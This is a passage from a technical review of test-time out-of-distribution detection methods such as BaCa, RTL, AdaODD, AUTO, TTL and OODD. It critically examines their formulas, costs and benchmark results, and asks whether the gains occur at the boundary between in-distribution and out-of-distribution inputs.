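The paper does not explain how BaCa converts the attention output, a vector with d components, into a single score, a. The score must lie between 0 and 1 because the training loss takes the logarithms of a and 1 − a. Different conversions would produce different detectors. BaCa might compare the output with the query and rescale the similarity, or it might multiply the output by a learned vector and apply a sigmoid function to map the result to a number between 0 and 1.

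Two other details are unclear. The paper defines W_K and W_V as m × d matrices, which can multiply M only if m equals d. Its description of the ID dictionary also mentions picking only the m-th largest cosine similarity, which is OODD's rule and would make attention unnecessary. Anyone who reimplements BaCa should take these steps from the released code.

The three matrices have to be trained during testing. The loss treats the entries of each dictionary as correctly labelled:

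L = −E_ID[log a_ID + log(1 − a_OOD)] − E_OOD[log(1 − a_ID) + log a_OOD]

E_ID and E_OOD are averages over the two dictionaries. Suppose an entry in the OOD dictionary has a_ID = 0.6 and a_OOD = 0.5, which gives a loss of 1.61 and an S_attn of −0.1. If training changes the outputs to 0.2 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.33 and S_attn rises to 0.7. If the entry is really an ID graph with the wrong pseudo-label, the loss falls by the same amount but the score gets worse, so a falling loss is no evidence of better detection.

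During training, each entry serves as a query to the dictionary that contains it, so its most similar match is itself. Unless the code excludes this match, the loss might also fall merely because the attention module learns to recognise stored entries, without learning anything useful about new graphs.

The weight β controls how far recalibration can change the order. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, S_attn lies between −1 and 1, so two graphs can swap places only if their initial scores differ by less than 2β. With β = 0.1, the smallest value Hou and colleagues tested, recalibration can reorder only graphs whose initial scores differ by less than 0.2. With β = 1, the limit is 2. A small β restricts reordering to graphs with similar initial scores, which suits a method aimed at the ID/OOD boundary, but the right value depends on the scale of the initial score.

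D2GO, an earlier method from the same group, needs a hand-set weight to balance its two dictionaries. Hou and colleagues present attention as a way to avoid that weight, but BaCa still has β and m to set, and they chose its main settings by grid search. Choosing settings by AUROC requires labelled OOD graphs, which a deployed detector lacks.

For a dictionary of l entries, computing the similarities takes on the order of dl operations per graph, and each insertion into a queue takes on the order of log l. Hou and colleagues estimate the attention step at 2md operations and call it negligible, but their estimate leaves out the learned matrices and the training steps. If the matrices have d rows and d columns, computing the keys and values takes about 2md² operations, which is d times their estimate. The total may still be modest for small molecules, but generating l artificial graphs of N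 nodes adds on the order of lN² operations.

### RTL: regressing the score on the features

Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, need neither a memory of individual samples nor pseudo-labels. Their method, RTL, assumes that the initial score s of an input is roughly a linear function of its features z, plus an error:

s = zᵀw + ε

RTL estimates w by least squares from the test inputs and replaces each initial score with the regression's prediction. If Z contains the feature vectors as rows and s the initial scores, then

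w = (ZᵀZ)† Zᵀs, S(x) = zᵀw

where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which also works when ZᵀZ has no ordinary inverse.

Suppose three known moths have the features (1, 0) and initial scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three unknown moths have the features (0, 1) and initial scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The regression gives w = (0.2, 0.6), so every known moth now scores 0.2 and every unknown moth scores 0.6. The unknown moth that first scored 0.1 rises to 0.6 because the other two moths with the same features scored high.

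The correction works because the error on that one moth was unusual for its group. RTL can average out errors that vary between similar inputs, but not errors they share. If the classifier had confidently mistaken all three unknown moths for a known species and scored each 0.1, the regression would have learned that low score too.

Logit-based scores should have some linear relation to the features, since the logits are linear functions of the features. Fan and colleagues found a rough linear trend for several initial scores on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues object that the features of hard OOD inputs overlap with those of ID inputs, so a linear function can't separate them.

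Fan and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that the true scores zᵀw separate all OOD inputs from all ID inputs by a margin t, and that the errors are independent, average zero and have a spread of at most about ν. RTL then ranks every input correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if

t/ν > min{ 2√(2 log(n/δ)), 2√(2r log(2r/δ)) }

where n is the number of inputs and r is the rank of Z, the number of independent directions in the features.

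The condition is so strict that the theorem has little bearing on the ID/OOD boundary. With δ = 0.05 and r = 1, the most favourable case, t must be at least 5.4 times ν. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation ν, an initial score with that margin already has an AUROC above 99.99%. The theorem therefore shows that RTL preserves an excellent score. Evidence that it improves a mediocre one has to come from experiments, and the results are mostly favourable. One exception is ODIN as the initial score on CIFAR-10, where RTL lowered AUROC from 90.96% to 86.10%.

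A variant called RTL++ tries to remove inputs with unusually large errors before the regression. It gives each input its own correction γᵢ and penalises the total size of these corrections:

minimise over w and γ: Σᵢ [ ½(sᵢ − zᵢᵀw − γᵢ)² + λ|γᵢ| ]

The penalty, known as the Lasso, leaves most γᵢ at zero. RTL++ then repeats the regression on the inputs with the smallest corrections, keeping 80% of inputs for CIFAR and 90% or 95% for ImageNet. The extra step is slow, and in the timing test by Yang and colleagues, RTL++ took 103.80 seconds on ImageNet-200, about ten times as long as OODD.

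Plain RTL needs few resources and works on a stream. ZᵀZ and Zᵀs are sums over inputs, so the detector can add each batch to running totals and discard the features. For 2,048 features, the totals take about 17 MB regardless of the stream's length. On CIFAR-10, with softmax as the initial score, FPR95 was 15.06% with batches of 32 and 12.30% with a single regression on the whole test set.

Early in the stream, while there are fewer inputs than features, the regression can usually reproduce every initial score exactly, so the scores don't change. A detector with 2,048 features would leave roughly its first 2,048 inputs uncorrected unless it reduced the number of features first. The running totals also keep every past input at full weight, so RTL adapts more slowly as the stream grows. Multiplying the old totals by a number slightly below one before adding each batch would be a simple remedy.

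### AdaODD: weighted nearest neighbours

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extend the nearest-neighbour score. Their method, AdaODD, starts with a memory of all training features and adds test samples to it. Each entry has a weight, and the score is the average weighted distance to the k nearest entries:

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ s₍ᵢ₎ · ‖z − z₍ᵢ₎‖

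Training features and test samples with an ID pseudo-label have a weight of 1. Test samples with an OOD pseudo-label have a larger weight κ, which is 5 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. To keep out doubtful samples, the detector uses a margin γ and stores an input as OOD only if its score is above γτ, and as ID only if it is below τ/γ. The margin is 1.5 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet it is 1, so practically every test image enters the memory.

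Without the larger weight, storing OOD samples would make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues give an example with k = 1 and a threshold of 1.0. An OOD input at (2, 2) is 1.4 away from the nearest ID entry, at (1, 1), so the detector rejects it. If the memory also contains an OOD entry at (2.5, 2.5), the nearest distance falls to 0.7 and the detector accepts the input. With κ = 5, the weighted distance to the OOD entry is 3.5, and the detector rejects the input again.

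The weight multiplies the distance, so it doesn't help when an OOD input is very close to the stored OOD entry. An input only 0.1 away would have a weighted distance of 0.5, and the detector would accept it. An exact copy would score 0, the most ID-like score possible. Averaging over many neighbours reduces this problem, and Zhang and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. But a forest camera that photographs the same resting moth hundreds of times could fill the neighbourhood with near-copies. OODD doesn't have this weakness, because its score always rises with similarity to the OOD memory.

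Zhang and colleagues considered a score closer to OODD's, which compares the distances to ID neighbours with those to OOD neighbours. This score reached an average AUROC of 99.77% when they supplied true OOD samples amounting to a tenth of the test set. AUROC fell to 1.82% when the detector had to collect the samples itself, which they attribute to the memory being empty at the start and to wrong pseudo-labels.

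Those causes can't be the whole explanation. Random errors would push AUROC towards 50%, while 1.82% means that the score ranked almost every pair of ID and OOD inputs the wrong way round. The printed formula could cause this reversal. It takes the k nearest entries from one combined memory and, in the sign convention used here, adds the distances to ID entries and subtracts the distances to OOD entries. An ID input whose neighbours are all ID entries therefore gets a positive score and looks more OOD-like than an input whose neighbours are all OOD entries, which gets a negative score. The same formula should have reversed the result with true OOD samples too, so the two experiments may have chosen neighbours differently. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against methods like OODD, which always compare the input with both memories.

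AdaODD adds little delay. It took 5.84 milliseconds per image on the CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 4.97 for the ordinary nearest-neighbour score, and it doesn't need to wait for a batch. Memory use is a greater concern because the published algorithm never removes an entry. With 2,048 features per image, storing 10,000 images a day would add about 82 MB daily, or 30 GB a year, and the search would slow down as the memory grew.

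### AUTO: updating the classifier

All the methods so far leave the classifier unchanged. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) changes the features by training the classifier on the test stream, one image at a time.

AUTO scores each image by its maximum softmax probability under the latest weights. It compares this confidence with two limits based on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the confidence on training images:

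m_in = μ + k₁σ, m_out = μ − k₂σ

AUTO gives an ID pseudo-label to images that score above m_in and an OOD pseudo-label to images that score below m_out, and it ignores the rest. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, μ was 0.9977 and σ was 0.0111, so any k₁ above 0.21 would put m_in above 1, the maximum score, and no image would get an ID pseudo-label.

AUTO stores one image for each known class and replaces it whenever a new image of that class passes the upper limit. It updates the weights only when it meets a presumed OOD image, usually with two training steps on the loss

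L = L_ID + L_OOD + 0.1 · L_SC

L_OOD is the outlier exposure loss, which favours equal class probabilities for that image. L_ID is the ordinary classification loss on the stored ID images. When the updated classifier and a frozen copy of the original predict different classes, L_SC pushes the updated one back towards the original prediction.

Training on outliers also lowers the classifier's confidence in ID images. AUTO therefore replaces the limit m_out with a running average of its old value and the confidence of each new presumed OOD image. Only images with confidence below the limit enter the average, so the limit can only fall.

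The two additional losses prevent the classifier from forgetting its original task. On CIFAR-100, training only on the presumed outliers reduced classification accuracy from 77.51% to 65.92%. Adding the stored ID images brought it back to 77.55%, and adding L_SC raised it to 77.90%. The losses protect accuracy less well on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 still lost 2.74 points.

Updating every weight in the network also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 64.57% and made processing 11.2 times slower than ordinary inference. AUTO updates only the last block of layers, which makes processing 3.4 times slower than ordinary inference, at about 17 milliseconds per image instead of 5. The method needs some training images to set its limits, but 100 worked nearly as well as all 50,000.

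Simpler updates are less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues retrained an energy-based detector after each detected OOD image, average FPR95 rose from 36.84% to 38.91%. They suggest that training on single images makes each step very noisy.

AUTO also depends on seeing enough OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and textures as the OOD data, its FPR95 was 19.11% when half of the images were OOD and 44.86% when a tenth were. Its mistakes are also harder to undo than those of methods that store features. An operator can delete a wrongly stored entry from a memory, but undoing a wrong training step means restoring an earlier copy of the weights and losing everything learned since.

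### TTL: learning text features

With a vision-language model such as CLIP, the detector can also store what it learns as text features. CLIP maps images and short texts to vectors in the same space, so it can classify a moth by comparing the photograph with the name of each known species. The unknown species are not on that list of names, so methods such as TTL learn text features for them from the test stream.

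Suppose v is the vector of an image, t₁, t₂, … are the fixed text vectors of the known classes, and u₁, u₂, … are learned vectors for OOD content, all of length one. A natural score for such a method is the share of the softmax that goes to the learned vectors:

S(x) = Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ/T) / [Σᵢ exp(v·tᵢ/T) + Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ/T)]

At T = 0.01, small differences in similarity have large effects on the score. With one vector of each kind, an image with a similarity of 0.25 to the known species and 0.27 to the learned vector scores 0.88. If its similarity to the known species were 0.30, it would score 0.05.

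A detector can train the vectors by raising this score for images with an OOD pseudo-label and lowering it for images with an ID pseudo-label, without changing either encoder. A hundred vectors of 512 numbers each take only about 0.2 MB. If the method learns the words of a text prompt instead of its final vector, each training step must also pass through the text encoder, which takes more compute.

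A learned text vector can summarise many images, whereas OODD's memory needs a separate entry for each. But averaging over images can hide the differences between several unknown species, and the vector is trained on the same kind of unverified labels that BaCa and AUTO use.

### Choosing a method

Access to the model is often the first constraint on the choice of method. A company that buys a classifier as a service may receive only features and scores. It can still use RTL, which needs no training data, or OODD and AdaODD if it has its own ID images to run through the encoder. AUTO requires the weights and enough computing power to train them during deployment.

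The stream of test images matters as much. On a forest camera that sees an unknown species once a week, AUTO would rarely have anything useful to learn from. OODD would also help little at first, though it would do less harm to the classifier. AdaODD's lack of delay would matter less there than in a system that must respond to every image immediately.

| Method | Access needed | Delay | Memory | Suitable stream |
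|---|---|---|---|---|
| OODD | Features; ID training images | Short; no training | Mostly ID features (5.2 GB for ImageNet-1K) | At least five stored samples of each unknown kind |
| BaCa | Graph features and initial scores | Batch processing and attention training | Two dictionaries and a small attention module | Short streams of graphs; the smallest test had about 70 |
| RTL | Features and initial scores | One batch, which can be as small as 32 | Fixed totals (17 MB for 2,048 features) | More inputs than features |
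| AdaODD | Features; ID training images | Under 1 ms more than nearest neighbour on CIFAR-10 | Grows with every stored sample | Moderate length, or longer with an added eviction rule |
| AUTO | All weights; a few ID training images | 3.4 times ordinary inference | One image per class and a second copy of the model | Long, with many OOD inputs |
| Learned text features (TTL) | A vision-language model | Training of the text features | Small set of text vectors | Enough OOD images to train the text features |

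## What the experiments show, and whether the gains lie at the boundary

Recalibration should help most with inputs near the ID/OOD boundary, because the initial score already works for the rest. Published experiments rarely test this directly, because they report AUROC or FPR95 for whole datasets. Readers have to infer where a gain lies by comparing near-OOD with far-OOD results, and recalibrated scores with initial ones.

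### BaCa on ten pairs of graph datasets

Hou and colleagues tested BaCa on ten pairs of graph datasets: eight of molecules, one of proteins and one of film collaborations. In each pair, one dataset is ID and the other OOD. They trained the encoder, a five-layer graph neural network, on 90% of the ID graphs and tested on the remaining 10% and an equal number of OOD graphs. Both datasets in a pair come from the same field and have similar features, so the task is closer to near-OOD than to far-OOD detection.

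BaCa reached an average AUROC of 85.26% over five runs. GOODAT, an earlier test-time method that trains a mask over the test graphs, had 76.89%, and GOOD-D, which does not use test graphs to adjust its scores, had 78.68%. Hou and colleagues took the figures for other methods from earlier publications and did not report FPR95.

The ablation removes one or both memories to measure their contribution. Without either memory, BaCa reduces to the initial score. The last column of the table uses the AUROC gain from both memories to calculate the net share of misranked ID and OOD graph pairs that they correct. For example, an increase in AUROC from 80% to 90% means that they correct half of the misranked pairs.

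| ID and OOD datasets | Neither memory | OOD memory only | ID memory only | Both | Misranked pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR, COX2 | 92.95 | 93.22 | 93.66 | 94.23 | 18% |
| PTC-MR, MUTAG | 77.59 | 85.71 | 84.65 | 86.53 | 40% |
| AIDS, DHFR | 99.24 | 99.80 | 99.50 | 99.86 | 82% |
| ENZYMES, PROTEIN | 63.14 | 65.51 | 66.30 | 67.10 | 11% |
| IMDB-M, IMDB-B | 75.14 | 78.50 | 79.83 | 80.93 | 23% |
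| Tox21, SIDER | 65.07 | 67.05 | 68.29 | 69.82 | 14% |
| FreeSolv, ToxCast | 77.62 | 74.84 | 75.60 | 83.12 | 25% |
| BBBP, BACE | 86.51 | 89.64 | 91.49 | 93.11 | 49% |
| ClinTox, LIPO | 76.92 | 78.60 | 80.02 | 82.57 | 24% |
| Esol, MUV | 77.62 | 92.51 | 94.54 | 95.31 | 79% |
| Average | 79.18 | 82.54 | 83.39 | 85.26 | 29% |

BaCa scores 8.4 points above GOODAT. The initial score alone averages 79.18%, which is 2.3 points above GOODAT, so about six points of the gain come from recalibration and the rest from the encoder.

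Recalibration corrected the smallest share of ranking errors on the two dataset pairs whose in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores overlapped most. On ENZYMES and Tox21, where the initial AUROC was about 64%, it corrected only 11% and 14% of the misranked sample pairs. On AIDS, where the scores barely overlapped initially, it corrected 82%.

The ID memory alone outperformed the OOD memory alone on eight of the ten pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from modelling the ID test graphs more accurately rather than from recognising OOD graphs that resemble earlier ones.

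### Oddities in BaCa's tables

With both memories removed, the AUROC is 77.62 ± 1.31 for both FreeSolv and Esol. Two unrelated pairs of datasets are unlikely to match to two decimals in both the average and the spread, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.

*GOOD-D* uses the same type of encoder and scored 70.48% on FreeSolv and 91.39% on Esol. If the true initial AUROC on Esol was close to 91%, recalibration added about four points there instead of 17.7, and the average gain over the ten pairs falls from 6.1 points to 4.7. If the FreeSolv entry is the wrong one and the true value was about 70%, the gain there was larger than the printed table shows. That would also explain why, in the table, each memory alone lowers AUROC on FreeSolv while the two together raise it.

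The rankings in the text also don't match the results table. According to the text, BaCa has the best AUROC on seven pairs and the second best on two, but in the table it ranks first on nine and third on the remaining one.

The other pair is IMDB-M and IMDB-B, two datasets from the same source whose graphs link actors who worked together on films. According to Hou and colleagues, the datasets differ only in their labels (IMDB-B has two classes of film, and IMDB-M has more). BaCa scored 80.93% on this pair, below both HGOE, which trains with auxiliary outliers (81.74%), and a Mahalanobis distance on the features of another encoder (81.38%). Hou and colleagues attribute this result to the similar structure of the graphs.

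But recalibration added 5.8 points on this pair, close to its average gain. The bigger problem was that the initial score had an AUROC of only 75.14%, compared with 79.71% for *GOOD-D*. The two datasets must also differ in more than their labels, or no detector that sees only the graphs could do much better than 50%.

### How precise is an AUROC from 68 graphs?

The PTC-MR test set has only about 34 ID graphs and as many OOD graphs. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC of A, here for n inputs in each group:

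SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random OOD inputs both outscore the same ID input, and Q₂ the probability that one OOD input outscores two ID inputs. The formula includes them because pairs that share an input are not independent. Two groups of 34 graphs give 1,156 pairs, but these provide much less information than 1,156 independent comparisons.

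BaCa's AUROC of 86.53% has a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 95%. The published spread over five runs is much smaller, at ±1.39 points. If all five runs used the same 68 test graphs, that spread reflects only randomness in the method and leaves out the variation from which graphs were in the test.

The gain of 8.9 points over the initial score is easier to establish than either AUROC because both scores rank the same graphs, so an unusually hard test set lowers both. If the two AUROCs were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 7.3 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and with a correlation of 0.8, it would be 3.4. The gain is therefore convincing only if the correlation is high. Resampling the test graphs and recomputing both AUROCs each time would show how uncertain the gain is,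 but this requires the individual scores.

The ten pairs together are better evidence than any one of them. AUROC rose on all ten, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 times if recalibration were as likely to hurt as to help. If we exclude the two pairs that share the duplicated entry, AUROC rose on all eight that remain, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. Both figures assume that nobody tuned the method on the test graphs, but Hou and colleagues do not say which graphs they used for their grid search.

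### BaCa's KL curve

Hou and colleagues also plot the KL divergence between the ID and OOD scores over the first 200 iterations on PTC-MR and MUTAG. The divergence rises gradually, which they present as a sign that the scores overlap less. They don't specify the direction of the divergence, how they estimated the densities, or whether they formed the two groups from true labels or pseudo-labels.

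They probably used true labels, because the AUROC curve next to it requires them. If so, the rise shows that the two sets of scores moved apart somewhere, though perhaps only among graphs that were already easy to classify. With 34 graphs in each group, the estimate also depends heavily on the method used to handle empty bins or smooth the tails. If they used pseudo-labels, the rise would show very little, because the attention module trains on stored graphs with those labels and would push the two groups apart even where the labels were wrong.

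The AUROC curve is better evidence, because it stays above the initial score's AUROC and depends only on how the scores rank the graphs. But neither curve shows what would happen in a stream. The test set has only about 68 graphs, so even at one graph per iteration, 200 iterations would go through it almost three times.

### OODD against plain nearest neighbours

Yang and colleagues report OODD's near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, which gives a more direct view of the boundary. The table compares OODD with the ordinary nearest-neighbour score by FPR95, in percent.

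| ID dataset | Near-OOD, nearest neighbour | Near-OOD, OODD | Far-OOD, nearest neighbour | Far-OOD, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.01 | 36.01 | 24.27 | 17.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.22 | 56.98 | 53.65 | 24.74 |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.18 | 53.70 | 27.27 | 20.89 |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.87 | 71.41 | 34.13 | 27.63 |

On average, far-OOD FPR95 fell by 12.2 points and near-OOD FPR95 by only two. Near-OOD detection got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The change on CIFAR-10 is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.4 points for each method.

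Near-OOD AUROC improved on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that AUROC gives a fuller picture than FPR95, which measures performance at a single point. But a deployed detector also operates at a single threshold, and on CIFAR-10 it would accept more near-OOD images after recalibration, despite the higher AUROC.

They attribute the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD data to the tails of the score distributions. The memory collects the inputs that score as most OOD-like. When the OOD data is far from the ID data, few ID images fall in that tail, so the memory holds mostly OOD images and raises the scores of other OOD images similar to them. Near-OOD images overlap considerably with ID images in the tail, so similarity to the stored entries is weaker evidence that an image is OOD.

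Contamination may not be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues filled the starting memory for CIFAR-10 with real images from the OOD test distribution, near-OOD FPR95 was 37.97%, still worse than without any memory. The test is imperfect because the starting entries gradually leave the queue. But the result fits the idea that the encoder gives these OOD images much the same features as ID images. If so, even correctly labelled entries would raise the scores of both.

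ImageNet-200 is the exception. Near-OOD FPR95 fell by 6.5 points there, about as much as far-OOD FPR95, and near-OOD AUROC rose more than far-OOD AUROC. Most of this improvement came from the queue of stored test samples. In an ablation that started from a near-OOD FPR95 of 60.57%, choosing better ID training features lowered it to 58.92%, while adding the queue alone lowered it to 53.85%.

The choice of initial score can matter more than recalibration. On ImageNet-1K, the uncorrected energy score had a near-OOD FPR95 of 68.56% and an AUROC of 75.89%, both better than OODD's 71.41% and 72.66%. Adding OODD's memory to the energy score raised near-OOD AUROC by another point. On CIFAR-100, the same addition raised far-OOD AUROC by eight points but near-OOD AUROC by only 0.07.

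### Which far-OOD images does OODD correct?

The largest improvement, on CIFAR-100, comes mainly from two of the four far-OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues give uncorrected figures for three of the four datasets in their experiment on changing OOD data. If these are ordinary nearest-neighbour scores, the fourth figure, for handwritten digits, can be calculated from the average of 53.65%.

| Far-OOD dataset | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
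|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 48.6 | 3.2 |
| House numbers | 51.8 | 9.4 |
| Textures | 53.6 | 35.8 |
| Places | 60.7 | 50.6 |

About three quarters of the total reduction comes from the digits and house numbers. Images in these two collections look very alike, so a few stored examples can help identify thousands of others. Textures and scenes vary more, and many remain hard to detect.

Before recalibration, the detector accepted about half of the digits and house numbers as ID. These images are far from CIFAR-100 in meaning, but their initial scores lay well inside the ID range. OODD therefore corrected errors at the ID/OOD boundary, even though the benchmark counts these images as far-OOD. It could do so because the images' features resembled each other more than they resembled the ID features, a pattern that distance to the training data alone cannot capture.

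### When Places gets worse

OODD can also start from scores based on CLIP, such as MCM, which applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the names of the known classes. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, adding OODD to MCM lowered FPR95 from 30.91% to 2.22% on iNaturalist, from 37.59% to 21.49% on SUN (a collection of scenes) and from 57.77% to 30.69% on Textures. On Places, FPR95 barely changed (44.69% to 44.76%), and AUROC fell from 89.77% to 87.10%.

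A second test gave a similar result. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *TTL* that OODD had an FPR95 of 41.91% on Places, slightly better than MCM's, but its AUROC was again lower, at 88.13%.

The faulty labels described earlier may be partly responsible, since 59.5% of the inspected Places images contained objects from ImageNet-1K classes. If OODD stores a photograph of a dining room as OOD, it may raise the scores of ID photographs of dining tables. The initial score also matters. With NegLabel, which compares each image with unrelated labels as well as the known classes, OODD lowered FPR95 on Places from 35.59% to 30.68%.

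The same fault makes good results on Places hard to interpret. A detector that treated every image with an ID object as ID would accept about 57% of the dataset. TTL accepts 15.86%, so if the inspected sample is representative, it rejects at least 73% of the images that contain ID objects, and the benchmark counts these rejections as correct. TTL has probably learned what scenes from Places look like, which helps only if the detector is meant to reject such scenes rather than recognise the objects in them.

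### DCAC improves near-OOD detection more evenly

Wu and colleagues tested DCAC on the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, NINCO and SSB-hard. They combined it with several existing scores on a ResNet-50 and on CLIP. The table gives FPR95 (in percent) for five of these scores before and after adding DCAC.

| Initial score | NINCO, before | NINCO, after | SSB-hard, before | SSB-hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
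| Softmax (ResNet-50) | 75.94 | 70.58 | 84.54 | 74.49 |
| ASH-S (ResNet-50) | 65.02 | 63.36 | 82.53 | 69.95 |
| MCM (CLIP) | 79.50 | 75.34 | 89.90 | 83.40 |
| LoCoOp (CLIP) | 78.27 | 73.82 | 87.92 | 81.82 |
| CSP (CLIP) | 69.01 | 66.71 | 82.74 | 78.90 |

All ten results in the table improved. With ASH-S, which discards most of the activations in the last feature layer, the average near-OOD FPR95 fell by 7.1 points and the average on four far-OOD datasets by 6.6. With CSP, which adds labels unrelated to the known classes, the reductions were 3.1 and 3.2 points. DCAC seems to help near-OOD images about as much as far-OOD ones, at least in percentage points, but with MCM the reduction was much larger for far-OOD images (about 18 points) than for near-OOD ones (about five).

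DCAC may help more consistently than OODD because it stores uncertain images for each predicted class instead of the most OOD-like ones. But DCAC also corrects the logits instead of the final score, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

The improvement was smaller on NINCO than on SSB-hard for all five scores, averaging 3.6 points against 7.8. NINCO is the better test of the boundary because it avoids the faulty labels that are common in SSB-hard. SSB-hard also has several times as many images, which gives the cache more images to draw on. On NINCO, all five recalibrated scores still accepted at least 63% of OOD images.

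### TTL can make near-OOD detection much worse

Ye and colleagues tested TTL, with MCM as its initial score, on the same near-OOD and far-OOD groups used for OODD. For ImageNet-1K, they also tried FA, a stronger score based on text prompts learned from labelled ID images.

| ID dataset and initial score | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MCM | 35.00 → 30.25 | 91.00 → 93.60 | 12.57 → 1.07 |
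| CIFAR-100, MCM | 91.01 → 52.34 | 70.53 → 82.33 | 73.27 → 0.21 |
| ImageNet-200, MCM | 63.66 → 48.16 | 83.66 → 87.75 | 17.97 → 7.89 |
| ImageNet-1K, MCM | 84.17 → 89.44 | 69.22 → 56.30 | 44.39 → 19.88 |
| ImageNet-1K, FA | 69.21 → 56.53 | 77.97 → 83.33 | 25.78 → 13.62 |

On ImageNet-1K with MCM, TTL greatly improved far-OOD detection but lowered near-OOD AUROC by 13 points, to little better than chance. Tests on far-OOD data alone would not have shown this drop.

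Ye and colleagues think MCM separates near-OOD images from ImageNet-1K too poorly for recalibration to work. The results with FA support this explanation, since TTL lowered near-OOD FPR95 by 12.7 points when FA replaced MCM. But the initial score's AUROC can't be the whole explanation, because MCM started from almost the same near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 (70.53%, compared with 69.22% on ImageNet-1K), and TTL raised it by nearly 12 points there. The number of classes or the way the features overlap may also matter.

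FA did not help the other methods as much. Adding OODD to FA lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 69.21% to 60.06%, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 77.97% to 77.31%. AdaND trains a separate detector on the stream, and AdaNeg adapts a fixed list of OOD labels to the test images. Adding either one to FA worsened both metrics on near-OOD data but improved FPR95 on far-OOD data.

The far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 also deserves some caution. An average FPR95 of 0.21% over four datasets means no single dataset's FPR95 can exceed 0.84%. In a separate CIFAR-100 experiment in the same paper, TTL's FPR95 was 6.65% on Places365, one of the four datasets. The two experiments may use different images, but the gap is large.

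### Other recent results

Newer methods try to keep ID samples from contaminating what the detector learns. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as OODD, criticises OODD and similar methods for overlooking ID images that are easily mistaken for OOD ones. It shows that SUN scenes still overlap with the tail of the ID scores under InterNeg, an earlier method that learns from presumed OOD images.

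TINS learns a text vector t from each presumed OOD image with features v, while keeping t away from the average image μ_c of each of the C known classes:

L = 1 − cos(t, v) + λ · (1/C) Σ_c [1 + cos(t, μ_c)]

It then discards t if t is at least as similar to any class's average as that class's own name is. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, TINS averaged 6.72% FPR95 on a benchmark of four OOD datasets, compared with 14.04% for InterNeg. But the penalty has a drawback near the boundary. An unknown moth that closely resembles a known one should have a text vector close to the known class, but the loss discourages such vectors and the filter may remove them.

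Some near-OOD results are better. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method with AdaNeg on ImageNet-1K. Its method had an FPR95 of 55.11% on SSB-hard, against 74.91% for AdaNeg, and 50.60% on NINCO, against 60.10%. The difference was smaller on Textures, a far-OOD dataset, at 15.17% against 21.40%. A method can therefore improve on AdaNeg by more percentage points near the boundary than far from it.

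Changing or supplementing the initial score may achieve as much. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a "subspace signal" to several existing scores. This lowered average near-OOD FPR95 from 74.09% to 60.12% for maximum softmax probability, and from 59.02% to 52.62% for the GEN score. GEN without the signal was slightly better than maximum softmax probability with it.

### How much of the gain lies at the boundary?

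Whether the gains lie at the boundary depends on whether "boundary" refers to scores or to meaning. FPR95 falls only when the detector rejects OOD inputs that it accepted before recalibration. Those inputs had scores in the ID range, on the wrong side of the threshold, so in terms of scores the reductions in FPR95 are gains at the ID/OOD boundary, even for house numbers. KL, by contrast, could have risen through changes to OOD inputs that the detector already rejected.

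The gains are smaller and less reliable for inputs close in meaning to the known classes. The next table shows changes in FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, in percentage points. The far-OOD group for DCAC differs from the one for the other methods, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method and initial score | Change on near-OOD | Change on far-OOD | Near-OOD still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OODD, nearest neighbour | +0.5 | −6.5 | 71% |
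| DCAC, ASH-S | −7.1 | −6.6 | 67% |
| DCAC, CSP | −3.1 | −3.2 | 73% |
| AdaNeg, NegLabel | −1.9 | −2.3 | 67% |
| TTL, MCM | +5.3 | −24.5 | 89% |
| TTL, FA | −12.7 | −12.2 | 57% |

In this table, the average near-OOD reduction is about a third of the far-OOD reduction, and it compares even less favourably as a proportion of errors. TTL with FA, which has the best near-OOD result here, removed 18% of the near-OOD errors and 47% of the far-OOD errors. Faulty labels explain only some of the remaining errors. A detector that treated every image with an ID object as ID would accept about 20% of the near-OOD images on average, counting the two datasets equally, which is still far below 57%.

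The pattern fits the causes of overlap described earlier. Stored samples can reveal a group of OOD inputs that have familiar scores but distinctive features. They add little if the encoder gives unknown inputs the same features as known ones. The graph results are consistent with this, since recalibration corrected the smallest share of errors where the initial scores overlapped most.

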